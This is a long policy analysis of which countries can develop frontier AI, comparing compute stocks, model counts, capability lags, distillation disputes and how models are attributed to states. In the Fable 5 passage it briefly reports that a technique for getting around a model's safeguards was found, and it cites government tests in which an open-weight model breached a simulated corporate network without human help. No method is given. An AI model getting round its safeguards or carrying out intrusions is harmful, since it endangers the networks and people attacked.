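# Which States Can Develop Frontier AI: Indicators, Rankings and Where the Line Falls

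## What it means for a state to be capable of frontier AI development

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence model at or near the highest level of capability at a given date. In 2026 these include the strongest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. They write software and operate computers for hours at a time. The same abilities can help someone break into a network. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that they can also help someone work towards a chemical or biological weapon. Firms in the United States and China build most frontier models. Who else could build them matters for export controls, which limit access to the chips needed for training, and for proposed international agreements under which states would agree not to train models beyond some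 point.

Some writers define the frontier by training computation instead of capability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reserves the term for the models trained with the most computation so far. Computation is easier to measure than capability, but it is only a proxy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the best American and Chinese models are not always the ones trained with the most computation.

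### What building one takes

Frontier AI development needs tens of thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, use a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit for 2026. Such a cluster costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of grid supply. Developers use it for training runs, the computations that fit a model to data. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations on real numbers (FLOP) it performs.

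A worked case gives the scale. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 FLOP a second, and a training run might get 30 per cent of that out of it. One chip would need more than 10,000 years for the job; 100,000 chips need about 39 days. At two dollars per chip per hour, the bill comes to some 190 million dollars. (Analysts use the H100 as a common unit: they convert other chips into H100-equivalents by rated speed, and the total for a country is its compute stock.)

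The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Before it, a developer spends months on smaller trial runs, on generating training data and on models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about five billion dollars on research computation in 2024, of which the final runs of released models took 9.6 per cent. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimated 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The error bars are wide, but all three firms spent most of the money on work other than final runs. A state that can afford a final run may therefore be unable to afford the research programme it depends on.

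Research staff account for another quarter to half of development cost, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, and having the money does not guarantee being able to hire them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta, which had plenty of chips and data but still appeared to struggle in late 2025 because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. Data is the most widely available input, since most of it is on the public internet. The expensive part is the labelling and correction that developers buy from experts and do not share.

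The developer then has to repeat all of this for the next model. OpenAI committed to spend about 50 billion dollars on computation in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in 17 billion dollars of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss. Leicht, who writes on AI strategy for middle powers, adds revenue to the usual list of inputs because a developer without paying customers needs somebody else to fund each new generation.

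No amount of one input fully makes up for the lack of another. The input a state is shortest of, its binding input, limits what it can build, however much it has of the others.

### Frontier holders, second-tier states and dependent states

A frontier holder is a state whose resident developers train models at or close to the frontier and can keep doing so. The definition includes this ability to continue because a state might reach the frontier once on imported chips and then lose its chip access, which is its legal and practical ability to keep obtaining advanced chips. Abecassis and colleagues set a similar condition for "frontier AI states", which must be able to advance their models continuously.

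A capable second-tier state trains competitive models that trail the frontier, or could reach the frontier within a few years through a large national effort. A dependent state uses frontier AI from elsewhere and has no realistic way to build its own.

Much of the literature sorts states into two classes. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish producer states from all others, which they call dependent "to varying degrees". This division is enough for a study of who can lose access to foreign models, but it is too coarse for an agreement on restraint. It puts a country with laboratories, engineers and large data centres in the same class as a country with none of them, although only the former could plausibly break such an agreement by itself within a few years.

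### Has built, could build alone, could build with partners

Rankings of national AI strength often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Schwab and colleagues use a simple rule to judge whether a state's industry has already built a frontier model. A jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer if, according to published outside estimates, no firm headquartered there had trained a model at or above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. France and Canada are their boundary cases, because Mistral AI and Cohere both train and release general-purpose models but fall below the threshold. The rule is clear and checkable, but it covers only what firms have already done, and it doesn't distinguish a firm that chose to train a smaller model from one that had no choice.

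Whether a state could build such a model alone is a forecast that means little without a deadline. Over one year, the answer depends mostly on chips already installed and people already employed, while five years gives a government time to build power stations. Woodward and Rogoyski note that even the United States and China rely on foreign chokepoints, such as advanced lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories, so no state qualifies if "alone" is read strictly. The more useful definition is a national project that may still buy its equipment abroad. Even under that definition, Abecassis and colleagues doubt that any of the mid-sized economies could sustain a frontier programme on domestic computing capacity, short of a wartime economy. Their assessment leaves open whether some of those states could build a single model, which is less demanding.

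Informed people disagree about whether mid-sized economies could develop frontier AI together. Abecassis and colleagues, who advocate such a partnership, argue that it could produce frontier models within a few years. They point to the European Union's plan for five "gigafactories" of at least 100,000 AI chips each. Woodward and Rogoyski count some 550,000 chips at Colossus 2, a single site belonging to the American firm SpaceXAI. Reed reports Leicht's estimate that an allied frontier project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The think tank Brookings says that five American technology companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone, which no coalition of middle powers could match.

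These positions are closer than they look. The *Blueprint* concedes that keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take far more investment than the coalition's members have planned. Its argument supports the claim that the coalition could reach the frontier, but its case for staying there is much weaker and relies on clever choices of research direction to make up for smaller budgets.

### Near the best system, or past a fixed level

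Whether a state counts as capable also depends on the standard used. The standard can be relative, based on how close the state is to the best system today, or absolute, based on whether it can reach a fixed level of capability, such as one that governments consider dangerous.

The two can give opposite answers because of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that reduce the computation needed for a given performance. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that this requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 23 in three years, and the job that took 100,000 chips 39 days could be done in the same time with about 4,400. Chips also improve. They conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model, and say that a developer in 2026 could replicate for single-digit millions of dollars a model that cost tens of millions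 to train in 2023.

None of this lets the follower catch up with the leader, which has the same improved methods and more chips to run them on. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that if a technique helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap in computation stays tenfold. Some techniques do favour the follower, above all distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computation needed several-fold, which is probably not enough to close a tenfold gap. A state can therefore pass one fixed level of capability after another for years without getting any closer to the frontier.

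Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, shows that a model can trail the leaders and still be able to carry out a cyber intrusion by itself. It is an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. British and American government testers, whose results Woodward and Rogoyski summarise, found it well behind the best closed models at cyber-attack. On a set of 41 recent software vulnerabilities, it never achieved the most severe kind of exploit, which the most capable closed models managed on about twenty. Yet in one attempt out of ten, it broke all the way through a simulated corporate network without human help.

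The relative standard suits export controls that aim to preserve a lead. The absolute standard may matter more for an agreement on restraint, because the harm the agreement is meant to prevent depends on what a system can do, regardless of its rank. For such an agreement, the capability lag (the time a follower needs to match a level the frontier has reached) is the delay before the danger spreads. Epoch AI has estimated that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year. If the leading states stopped at some level, the followers would be trying to reach a fixed level.

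However, followers catch up quickly partly because somebody else went first, published hints and sold access to a model that others could distil. There is nothing to copy at a capability level nobody has reached, and leaders who had stopped would give less away. How much followers save by imitation is uncertain. Denain and Wu expected firms behind the frontier to spend a smaller share on experiments; MiniMax did, but Z.ai did not. A cautious drafter would treat the recent speed of catching up as stronger evidence about existing levels than about the levels not yet reached, which an agreement would be most intended to prevent.

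### Attributing a firm's work to a state

Companies rather than governments build frontier models, so analysts have to attribute capability to states, and the result depends on the rule they use. For example, a firm based in one country might train a model in a second, in a data centre owned by investors from a third, on chips subject to licence conditions set by a fourth. Analysts would credit the model to a different state depending on whether they went by headquarters, territory, ownership or legal control.

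*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), published by the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, shows that two of these rules can rank the same countries in opposite order. It divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centres, and records which countries take part in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland account for nine positions in the chain, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory, including the assembly and testing of semiconductors. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's headquarters nor activity on a country's territory is enough to establish that the government controls anything.

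Assigning each model to the state where its developer is headquartered is the natural way to record who has built what. Schwab and colleagues chose this rule because a government can regulate a firm at the point where a model acquires its abilities. Territory matters more to an inspector, or to a government that wants to seize or unplug a machine. Ownership is harder to trace because developers rent computing capacity. SpaceX, for example, leases it to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. British policy already combines territory and ownership. According to Chatham House, the government's AI plan divides computing capacity into what the public sector owns or allocates, what private firms own inside the country, and what Britain reaches through partners abroad.

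Legal control means the power to order a firm to stop, and it can reach across borders. The United Arab Emirates has a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt AI campus, which would make it a considerable power if capability were judged by territory. But Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the chips are American and that the country accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get them. Legal control deserves the most weight for an agreement on restraint, since a government can promise only what it can enforce.

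### Building and using

A country can rely heavily on frontier AI without being able to develop it, and in June 2026 many governments learned the risk of that position. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners in cyber defence. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans.

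The government had learned of a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reasoning, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that less capable models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that these were the first export controls the United States had applied to an AI model instead of to the chips that train it. Alliance with Washington did not protect partner countries from the controls. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was extending access to its Mythos line to governments and institutions in fifteen of them, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026).

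A state can partly protect itself against a repeat by downloading an open-weight model in advance and running it on its own computers, since no foreign order can switch that copy off. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, while training at the frontier costs billions, and more each year. Governments often call both "sovereign AI", a label for state-backed efforts to build or control AI systems or infrastructure at home. The cheaper option keeps an existing model running but does not give the state the means to train its successor.

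## Domestic laboratories and the models they have built

The most direct evidence that a country can train a frontier model is that a developer there has already trained one, or something close to it. A government can buy chips or fund a research institute without getting a competitive model. A finished model shows that someone in the country combined the necessary chips, staff, data and money successfully. A strong model establishes the minimum its makers could do when they trained it. The absence of one does not prove that a country is incapable, because it may never have tried.

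### Counting models by country

Most national counts come from one database, in which the research group Epoch AI records more than 3,500 machine-learning models going back to 1950. Epoch AI calls a model "notable" if it advanced the state of the art on a recognised benchmark (a standard test), attracted many citations or users, cost over a million dollars to train, or has historical importance. A "large-scale" model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. A "frontier" model ranked in the top ten by training computation when it came out, so a capable model trained with relatively little computation doesn't get the label.

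Whether a model counts as notable is partly a matter of judgement. According to the *Inclusion* page of Epoch AI's database documentation, staff may add a model at their own discretion, and less prominent releases can take months to appear.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has the best-known count. It sorts the 2025 models that Epoch AI lists as notable by country, with 50 for the United States, 30 for China, 5 for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. A model counts for every country where at least one author of the paper introducing it works, so some models count more than once.

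Frequent releases raise these totals. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had seven, although both firms worked at or near the frontier. One company can largely determine a small country's total. LG AI Research, the laboratory of the Korean electronics group, produced four notable models that year.

The tally of large-scale models is less subjective. By September 2025, Epoch AI had recorded 320 from the United States, 169 from China, 45 from the European Union and 42 from the United Kingdom. But a model counts as large-scale at only 10^23 training operations, a thousandth of California's threshold of 10^26. A cluster of 100 H100 chips could perform that many in about 39 days, for roughly $190,000. By August 2026, the list behind Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) included twenty countries and territories, among them Bulgaria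 and Ukraine.

India is missing from that list, probably because of a gap in the data. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) includes a 105-billion-parameter model from the Indian company Sarvam, released in March 2026. Training takes about six operations for each parameter in use and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Even if Sarvam's model uses only a tenth of its parameters at a time, its training would pass 10^23 operations after about 1.6 trillion tokens, and Stanford HAI puts leading training sets at tens of trillions.

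### Weighting by training computation

Counting models gives a small model the same weight as a huge one. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* instead adds up the estimated training computation of the models Epoch AI lists as notable, splitting joint models equally between the countries involved. On this measure, the United States and China account for nearly all the computation, and South Korea's five models or France's one add very little.

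Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American firm xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Its estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released that November, is 4.2 × 10^24. By these estimates, Grok 4 took about 120 times as much computation to train.

The weighted shares are less reliable than the counts. Poleg could include only models with a numerical estimate, and Epoch AI has none for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro, so the American total is too low. Some of the existing estimates are also very rough. Epoch AI labels its Grok 4 estimate "speculative", meaning that the true figure could be 30 times larger or smaller.

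More computation does not reliably produce a better model. Grok 3 took an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train and scored 138.7 on Epoch AI's index of capability. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had released a month earlier, scored 139.3 with roughly a ninetieth of the computation. Weighting by computation is a reasonable guide to who has been able to pay for the largest training runs, but analysts need test scores to judge how good the resulting models were.

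### How far behind the followers are

Any one benchmark favours some skills over others, and models eventually reach its maximum score. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Frontier scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

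Capability lag is the time a model takes to match a score after a leading model first reaches it. American developers built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

The estimated lag can vary a lot with the method, because developers release models in jumps. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139 in January 2025, between OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 137 in September 2024, and o1, which scored 143 that December. R1 was 34 days behind counting from o1 and 130 days behind counting from o1-mini. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the first count understates the lag and the second overstates it, and prefers to fit a smooth line through the leaders' scores. A line that starts at o1-mini and rises by 14 points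 a year puts R1 about two months behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. It uses a different composite, the Progress Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match or beat its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

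Even the 93-day figure depends on the date used. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model. But Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, as Willison recorded at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The lag was 52 days on that date.

Raschka compared open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo, an American model, trails Kimi, and some Chinese developers keep strong models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. Because Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, China's lag on this index is at most 93 days.

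Other tests place the same model differently. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. A model can do better on set questions than in daily work, and 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* for the Chinese technology site IT Home, reported that K3.1 Pro ranked 13th on Agent Arena, which draws on how real users react during long tasks.

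Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. Both figures can be right, because closed models had been at the open models' level four months earlier and had improved faster than usual since then. At the usual pace, open models would need almost seven months to reach the level closed models had in May 2026.

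The followers are further behind on cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Using its own tests, Britain's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two slightly older Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are four to seven months behind. The gap for open-weight models was six to ten months through most of 2025.

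The headline lags are probably too short. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. This is probably because developers, deliberately or not, train on material that resembles the public tests. Doing so raises every developer's scores, but apparently raises the followers' scores more.

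Percentage gaps are the least informative way to compare American and Chinese models, because their meaning depends on the scale. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites the AI Index's finding that the two countries' best models are 2.7 per cent apart. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-5 beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 15 per cent, although more than a year of rapid progress separates them. A gap of 2.7 per cent at GPT-5's level would be four points on that scale, or between three and four months of progress.

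### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these lags are between models that outsiders can access. Developers finish a model before releasing it and keep some models for themselves or for chosen customers. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier, with private models.

The size of this distortion depends on the difference between the two sides' delays. If American developers held a finished model for five months before release and Chinese developers for one month, a public lag of three months would mean a real lag of seven. If both sides waited equally long, the public and real lags would be the same. Nobody outside the companies knows the delays well enough to correct for them.

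National counts can also miss undisclosed models. Our World in Data warns that Epoch AI's database may omit proprietary and secret models, and a government programme that published nothing would not appear in it at all. Stanford HAI finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, training data and training time of several of their largest models. Test scores cannot show that a state has no better model in reserve, so inspectors under an agreement on restraint would need access to developers and data centres.

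### Laboratories outside the United States and China

Several other countries have developers that train general-purpose models. A model trained from scratch is stronger evidence of its developer's abilities than one adapted from weights that somebody else published. Adapting is far cheaper and can give a government or company a useful product, but it skips pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words. Pre-training requires a developer to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks.

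The table lists substantial models from the main groups, with their release dates. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called "active" parameters, for each token. The last column is based on the developers' own descriptions.

| Country | Developer | Model | Parameters | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral AI | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 675 billion, 41 billion active | From scratch |
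| Canada | Cohere | Command A (March 2025) | 111 billion | From scratch |
| South Korea | SK Telecom | A.X K1 (January 2026) | 519 billion, 33 billion active | From scratch |
| South Korea | LG AI Research | K-EXAONE (January 2026) | 236 billion, 23 billion active | From scratch |
| United Arab Emirates | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | K2-V2 (December 2025) | 70 billion | From scratch |
| Japan | NTT | tsuzumi 2 (October 2025) | 30 billion | From scratch |
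| India | Sarvam | Sarvam 105B (March 2026) | 105 billion | From scratch |

Mistral is the strongest European developer. Its Mistral Medium 3 scored 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, a level OpenAI's o1-mini had passed eight months earlier. DeepSeek's best model that month scored 142. The uncertainty in Mistral's score is large, with a range of 125 to 136, but even the top of that range is below DeepSeek's score.

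The size of Mistral Large 3 also suggests that Mistral is below the Californian threshold, as Schwab and colleagues found. With 41 billion active parameters, the model would need about 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, roughly ten times what developers normally use.

By the same calculation, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 104 billion active parameters according to 问舟, would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26. Unless Moonshot used an enormous amount of compute in the later stages of training, the model probably falls below the threshold too, even though it is about three months behind the leaders. A state's failure to cross the threshold is therefore weak evidence that it is far from the frontier, and in Mistral's case the scores are stronger evidence.

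Cohere has been moving away from the frontier by choice. It sells to businesses that want to run models on their own machines, and in February 2026 it released Tiny Aya, a family of small multilingual models with about three billion parameters. NTT has made a similar choice in Japan, designing tsuzumi 2 to run on a single chip. Other Japanese groups adapt existing models. The Swallow project, led by the Institute of Science Tokyo, trains Meta's Llama models further on Japanese text. These examples don't show what Canadian or Japanese engineers could build with a hundred times the budget.

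South Korea has gone furthest in treating independent training as a national goal. In August 2025 its government chose five teams to build a domestic foundation model, and in January 2026 it cut them to three: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. Naver, which runs the country's largest search engine, was one of the two teams dropped. Its model had an image-reading component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry ruled that this broke the requirement of independent development. Claims that a model was built from scratch therefore need checking, since a mostly original model can still contain foreign components.

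Developers in the United Arab Emirates and India have pre-trained their own models and adapted foreign ones. In Abu Dhabi, the Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 40B and 180B from scratch in 2023. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence adapted a Qwen model to make K2 Think, released in September 2025, and three months later released K2-V2, which it pre-trained itself. The university's models are harder to credit to one country because the institute that develops them also has laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris. In India, Sarvam adapted a Mistral model for its first large release, in 2025.

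These records show that all six countries have developers who can run a pre-training project of moderate size, which is much more than most states can demonstrate. The records leave open whether any of the six could match the leaders.

### Google DeepMind and the United Kingdom

Britain's position depends almost entirely on one company. DeepMind began as a London start-up, and Google bought it in 2014. Google DeepMind still has its headquarters and much of its research staff in London, and its Gemini models are close to the frontier. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If Gemini counts as British, the United Kingdom is the third country within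 reach of the frontier.

Datasets differ on whether they credit Google DeepMind's models to the United Kingdom. Epoch AI lists Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, which is probably why Britain has 42 large-scale models, almost as many as the European Union's 45. Stanford HAI files DeepMind's work under Google when it ranks organisations. It counts 12 notable models from Google in 2025 but only one from the United Kingdom, so it cannot have credited Britain with most of Google's. Malik's *70 Years of AI*, a student analysis of Epoch AI's database, attributes 7 per cent of the models that Epoch AI labels as frontier to Britain and 4 per cent to China. These figures cover decades of releases and assign each model to one primary country, so they are a poor guide to the present.

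The argument for counting Gemini as British is that many of the people who know how to build a frontier model live in London and work under British law. Experienced researchers take a long time to train and are hard to replace. A British government could also order the London office to stop work, which gives it some of the legal control that an agreement would need.

But a frontier holder has to be able to continue developing its models, and Britain could not do that with Gemini against Google's wishes. The American parent company supplies the money, chips and data centres, and it could move the work to California. The US government could also shut British researchers out of models they had helped to build by giving Google an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

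Google DeepMind's presence therefore does not make the United Kingdom a frontier holder. It gives Britain an unusually strong pool of talent, which would help considerably if the country or a group of allies set out to build their own model. If Britain signed an agreement to restrain AI development, it could bind DeepMind's staff in London, but stopping Gemini's development would require the United States to sign.

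### Models built partly by distillation

Distillation makes it harder to read a follower's success, because a distilled model's scores partly reflect the work of whoever built the stronger one.

The extent of distillation is disputed. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people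 familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A distilled model's performance still partly reflects its developer's own ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot would still have had to pre-train a model of that size however many answers it copied from other models. A distilled model can also surpass the model it learned from, because its developer can improve it with further training. 问舟 reproduces results in which K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

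Leading requires finding new methods without a stronger model to copy. Chinese developers may well be able to do this, but releasing a model months after a stronger one they had access to is not evidence that they can. The wider lag on private tests is consistent with heavy distillation, because a student model may pick up its teacher's answers to familiar questions more easily than the teacher's general ability, but it is equally consistent with ordinary tuning to public benchmarks.

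A change in access would provide better evidence. If American developers blocked distillation and the Chinese lag then grew from three months to a year, Washington's explanation would look right. If the lag stayed the same, or a Chinese model ranked first on tests with private questions, it would be hard to argue that Chinese companies can only follow.

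## Computing power: how national stocks are counted

Most comparisons of countries start with computing power, because what a developer can build next depends heavily on how many chips it can use. Test scores show only what it built some months ago, and a developer can copy a competitor's methods but not its chips. China has 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in one count and about 10 per cent in another. The figures differ because some analysts count the chips on a country's soil, while others count those its companies own, those that have crossed its border, or those its developers use. Analysts also add up the chips in different units.

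### Chips on a country's territory

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counts computing power by the country where it is located. Its dataset draws on company announcements, lists of scientific supercomputers and records of well-known models, and covers about 500 AI supercomputers that had opened since 2019. To qualify, a system needed chips suited to training, all on one campus, and had to open with at least 1 per cent of the speed of the world's leading system at the time. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the total performance in the dataset and China about 15 per cent. Britain, Germany and Japan, which have long histories in supercomputing, had marginal shares.

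Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the capacity that existed, based on a comparison with chip production and sales. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and probably a larger share of government machines than of company ones, because governments publicise theirs. After checking the country totals against other reports, they consider the shares broadly representative, though adding a single system can shift them noticeably. China's recorded share rose from about 20 per cent at the start of 2019 to about 40 per cent at the start of 2022 before falling to 15 per cent, and Pilz and colleagues do not know whether the rise was real.

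A search of public sources is also more likely to miss Chinese systems. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who use Epoch AI's data on large clusters, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

The count has also aged quickly. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace has held, the world has about eight times as much capacity in December 2026 as it had in March 2025, and most of today's chips are newer than the survey.

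### Chips a country's companies own

An ownership count starts from chip sales. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) takes estimates of how many chips each designer has sold and divides them among the buyers, using company disclosures and outside analysts' work. Because a handful of firms design nearly all AI chips, this method captures far more of the world's capacity than a search for data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

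The method is much less informative about countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists the largest American cloud companies and one frontier developer, xAI, and puts all Chinese customers into a single group. It does not show what French or Indian companies own.

Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling imply that China's share of the world's stock by ownership was about 9 per cent at the end of 2025. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. That puts the world's stock at about 22 million H100-equivalents and China's at about two million. Its low and high estimates of smuggling, 290,000 and 1.6 million, would put China's share at about 7 and 13 per cent.

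Some of the American figures are also indirect. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* explains how Epoch AI estimates Amazon's stock of Trainium2, a chip Amazon designs for itself. Two data centres that Amazon and Anthropic built held about 1.3 million of these chips in January 2026. Epoch AI guesses that this was around half of all those deployed, which implies a total of about 2.6 million. If the true share were 40 per cent, the total would be about 3.25 million.

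Amazon owns those chips and Anthropic uses them. Most frontier developers rent this way. Renting makes little difference to a national count while owner and tenant are both American, but a great deal when an American company owns a data centre in the Gulf or South-East Asia and rents it to customers from somewhere else.

### Chips that crossed the border

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a count based on customs records from around the world, to which it added chips that countries make for themselves. By this count, 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The remaining 18 per cent or so is spread across all other countries. In Pilz and colleagues' survey, those countries' share is only about 10 per cent, perhaps because the survey misses many unannounced mid-sized data centres.

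Trade statistics cover countries whose companies disclose nothing. But customs forms record the value and category of a shipment, not its computing capacity, so analysts have to infer the chips from the price. They also have to avoid counting a server more than once, since it may cross several borders between the factory and the data centre. Two countries can also report the same trade differently. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

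Arrivals also differ from the stock because some chips have failed or gone out of service since 2022. This error is probably minor, because capacity is growing so fast that the oldest chips make up a small part of the total.

### Chips a country's developers use

Counting chips by who uses them matters most for training, but no good count of this kind exists. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on Nvidia chips that it rents in a Malaysian data centre owned by an American firm. The chips would be counted as Malaysian by location or customs records, American by ownership, and Chinese only by use.

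US-headquartered cloud providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. After allowing for what American laboratories rent, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and nine million of these. Added to the roughly two million in China, this would give Chinese users between 13 and 55 per cent of the world's capacity.

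The upper end is not a believable estimate. Chinese customers cannot be renting most of what American laboratories leave over, because the same clouds also run their owners' products and serve businesses worldwide. But public data do not rule out, say, 20 per cent, which would be double the customs figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also gives a very wide range, and argues that Washington should require cloud providers to identify their customers.

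On 16 November 2026 the United States announced a rule that bars overseas data centres from using advanced AI chips to supply companies headquartered in China (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). If the rule works, China's share of computing power by use should fall towards its share by ownership. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether this has happened without better information about who rents which chips.

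### Why China's share differs between counts

| What analysts count | Source | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity on national territory, March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues | 75% | 15% |
| Capacity that national companies own, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | At least 71% | About 9% (range 7–13%) |
| Capacity that arrived or was made at home since 2022 | Epoch AI | 72% | About 10% |
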